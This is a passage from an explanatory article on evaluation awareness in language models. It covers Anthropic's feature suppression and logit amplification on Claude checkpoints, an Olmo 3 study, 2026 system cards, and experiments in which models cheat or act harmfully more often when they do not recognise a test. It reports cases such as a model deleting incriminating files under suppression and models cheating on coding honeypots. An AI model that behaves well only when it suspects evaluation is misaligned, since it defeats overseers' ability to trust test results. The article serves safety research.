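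The ranking calls for some caution because only two of the four features are in the top ten for the honeypots, alongside features for cautious refusals, JSON formatting and JavaScript. Researchers also chose and labelled the four by hand. The honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training, so a model might represent them as fake without spotting unfamiliar tests equally well. Some features also fell, including one for "mystical" and often harmful AI characters, which fits the view that behaviour really changed.

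Anthropic's second comparison uses only output scores. For each possible next token, it extends the change in the logit between an earlier model and the final one:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logit}_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\text{logit}_{\text{final}} - \text{logit}_{\text{earlier}}).$$

If a token's logit rose from 1 to 3, $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 5. Text generated this way described the honeypots as tests more often, and often sooner. In one scenario, the final model's text did not mention a test, but the amplified text described the situation as seemingly designed to pressure the model. The tendency was therefore present in the final model's probabilities before it appeared in its text. A purely behavioural method detected it, but that method requires full access to both models' logits.

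### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognising tests affects behaviour, Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's internal space that seemed related to this recognition, including the four features. Another four came from pairs of sentences, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as having a conversation. Researchers pushed the model's internal values away from one direction at a time, at every token, and counted harmful actions.

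| Test | Calls it a test, normally | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions reduced remarks about tests, and suppressing some of them produced harmful actions. Pushing along ten random features reduced the remarks less and produced no harmful actions, so not every disturbance of this size has the same effect. The honeypot set had 100 prompts and the sabotage set had 50, so "a few per cent" of the sabotage set is one or a few cases.

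The normal score on the honeypots offers little reassurance, because the model called more than 80 of the 100 scenarios tests, leaving fewer than 20 that it might not have recognised. No harmful actions in 20 trials is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. The rate of up to 9% under suppression falls within that range. It is also below the 11% of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, even though that model had nothing suppressed.

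One scenario suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention the test. The model normally refused to delete incriminating files, without saying that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, it deleted them. It wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for this model, and Anthropic says the intervention may simply have made it reason worse. Anthropic also cannot rule out that some directions represent good behaviour as well as recognition of tests.

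Anthropic took 1,000 responses from the early checkpoint, without any suppression, and examined those that did not mention a test. The four features distinguished harmful from harmless responses only slightly better than chance.

### Early and late checkpoints under the same intervention

Anthropic repeated the suppression on an earlier checkpoint, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally acted harmfully even without suppression. Suppression increased harmful actions more than it had in the final model, in some cases to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests probably explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways unrelated to recognising them.

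This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison isn't quite even because suppression had less effect on the final model. At the early checkpoint, it reduced remarks about tests to zero for almost every direction. The final model may have behaved better under suppression partly because it kept more of its ability to recognise tests.

The experiment intervened only on saved checkpoints, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had never learned to recognise tests. Finding out would require training again without the artificial scenarios, or with more realistic ones. The result also doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone because, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

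### An independent look at training stages

Few outsiders can examine how a commercial model was trained, but checkpoints from the open Olmo 3 models are public. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared four stages of Olmo 3's training at 7 and 32 billion parameters: the base model, two rounds of post-training, and a version trained to reason. At each stage, they looked for an internal direction that separates real users' messages from benchmark questions.

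The direction existed in the base models, separated the two kinds of text better after the first round of post-training, and barely changed afterwards. Yet the models' responses rarely showed any awareness of being tested. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with even a weak sign of it was 0.9% in the base model, 3.4% after the first round, 3.8% after the second, and 6.1% in the reasoning version. Prompts that looked more test-like internally were hardly more likely to produce such remarks, so counting remarks is a poor way to measure whether a model recognises a test.

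Pushing the models towards the test-like side of the direction increased the remarks. But Heidari and colleagues didn't measure the effect on harmful behaviour, so their study confirms that post-training strengthens the distinction but not that the distinction improves test scores. The direction might also partly track differences in style between benchmark questions and users' messages.

### What the developers reported in 2026

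Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one direction, again the one that distinguishes testing from conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the other directions or random controls had much less effect. The resulting rate was higher than those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Those models had nothing suppressed, so the comparison cannot show that Opus 4.6 had a stronger underlying tendency to misbehave.

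In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internals could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic said this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". A month later, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit.

The newest internal figures come from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to internal readings reviews each audit conversation, and a judge scores how much the model's recognition of a test shaped what it did. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached the level at which the readings connect recognition to a concrete choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, the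 model with the record scores.

Cheema objects that the card barely indicates whether the recognition made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Correcting the misbehaviour rate would require knowing the size and direction of that effect. The connection is also based on a judge's reading of each conversation, which is weaker evidence than suppressing the recognition and measuring how behaviour changes.

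OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, shows a similar pattern. In the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but shows more signs of evaluation awareness. Similar scores could therefore hide worse behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test. Most of these figures compare one released model with the next, so they are weaker evidence about training than the comparison of two Sonnet 4.5 checkpoints.

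### Who has checked

The outside results on Sonnet 4.5 concern only its behaviour, so the findings about its internals rest on Anthropic's own work. Even when a system card describes its methods in detail, its evaluators may all miss the same problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators belong to the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

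Outside assessors are only beginning to get access to training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four assessors, including Apollo and Goodfire, which studies model internals. Their access can include checkpoints and training data. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not reward subversion. OpenAI may ask the assessors to remove confidential details from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

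### What behaviour alone can settle

The most direct way to check whether a model behaves differently outside tests is to observe it there. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six models, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how well the models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

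The models' output described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones, though the test and real cases were only approximately matched. Models that correctly identified what the test measured succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that misidentified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower the misbehaviour rate, depending on what the model identifies as the test's purpose.

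Another method is to change what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and explicitly tentative experiment that added one sentence to a coding honeypot, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model cheated.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
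| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% |

The newer model seems to have improved by 46 points with the label and by 23 without it, so half of the apparent improvement depends on the model being told about the test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had real flaws, although it had hardly cheated in most of the honeypots.

A third kind of evidence comes from test situations that could just as easily occur in real use, so the model has no sign that it is being tested. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that Sonnet 4.5 improved in those too, so recognising tests can't be the main reason for its better scores. Anthropic likewise found no sharp difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in its staff's everyday use. But everyday use rarely offers a chance to sabotage research or destroy evidence, and Anthropic says it still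 needs to observe the model in fully realistic high-stakes scenarios.

Developers could run two versions of a test at every checkpoint, one labelled as a test and one unlabelled, using only the model's outputs. If misbehaviour fell on the labelled version but stayed level on the unlabelled one, the model would have learned to behave well when told it was being tested. If misbehaviour fell on both together, the model's behaviour might have changed in general, or it might have learned to recognise the test without the label.
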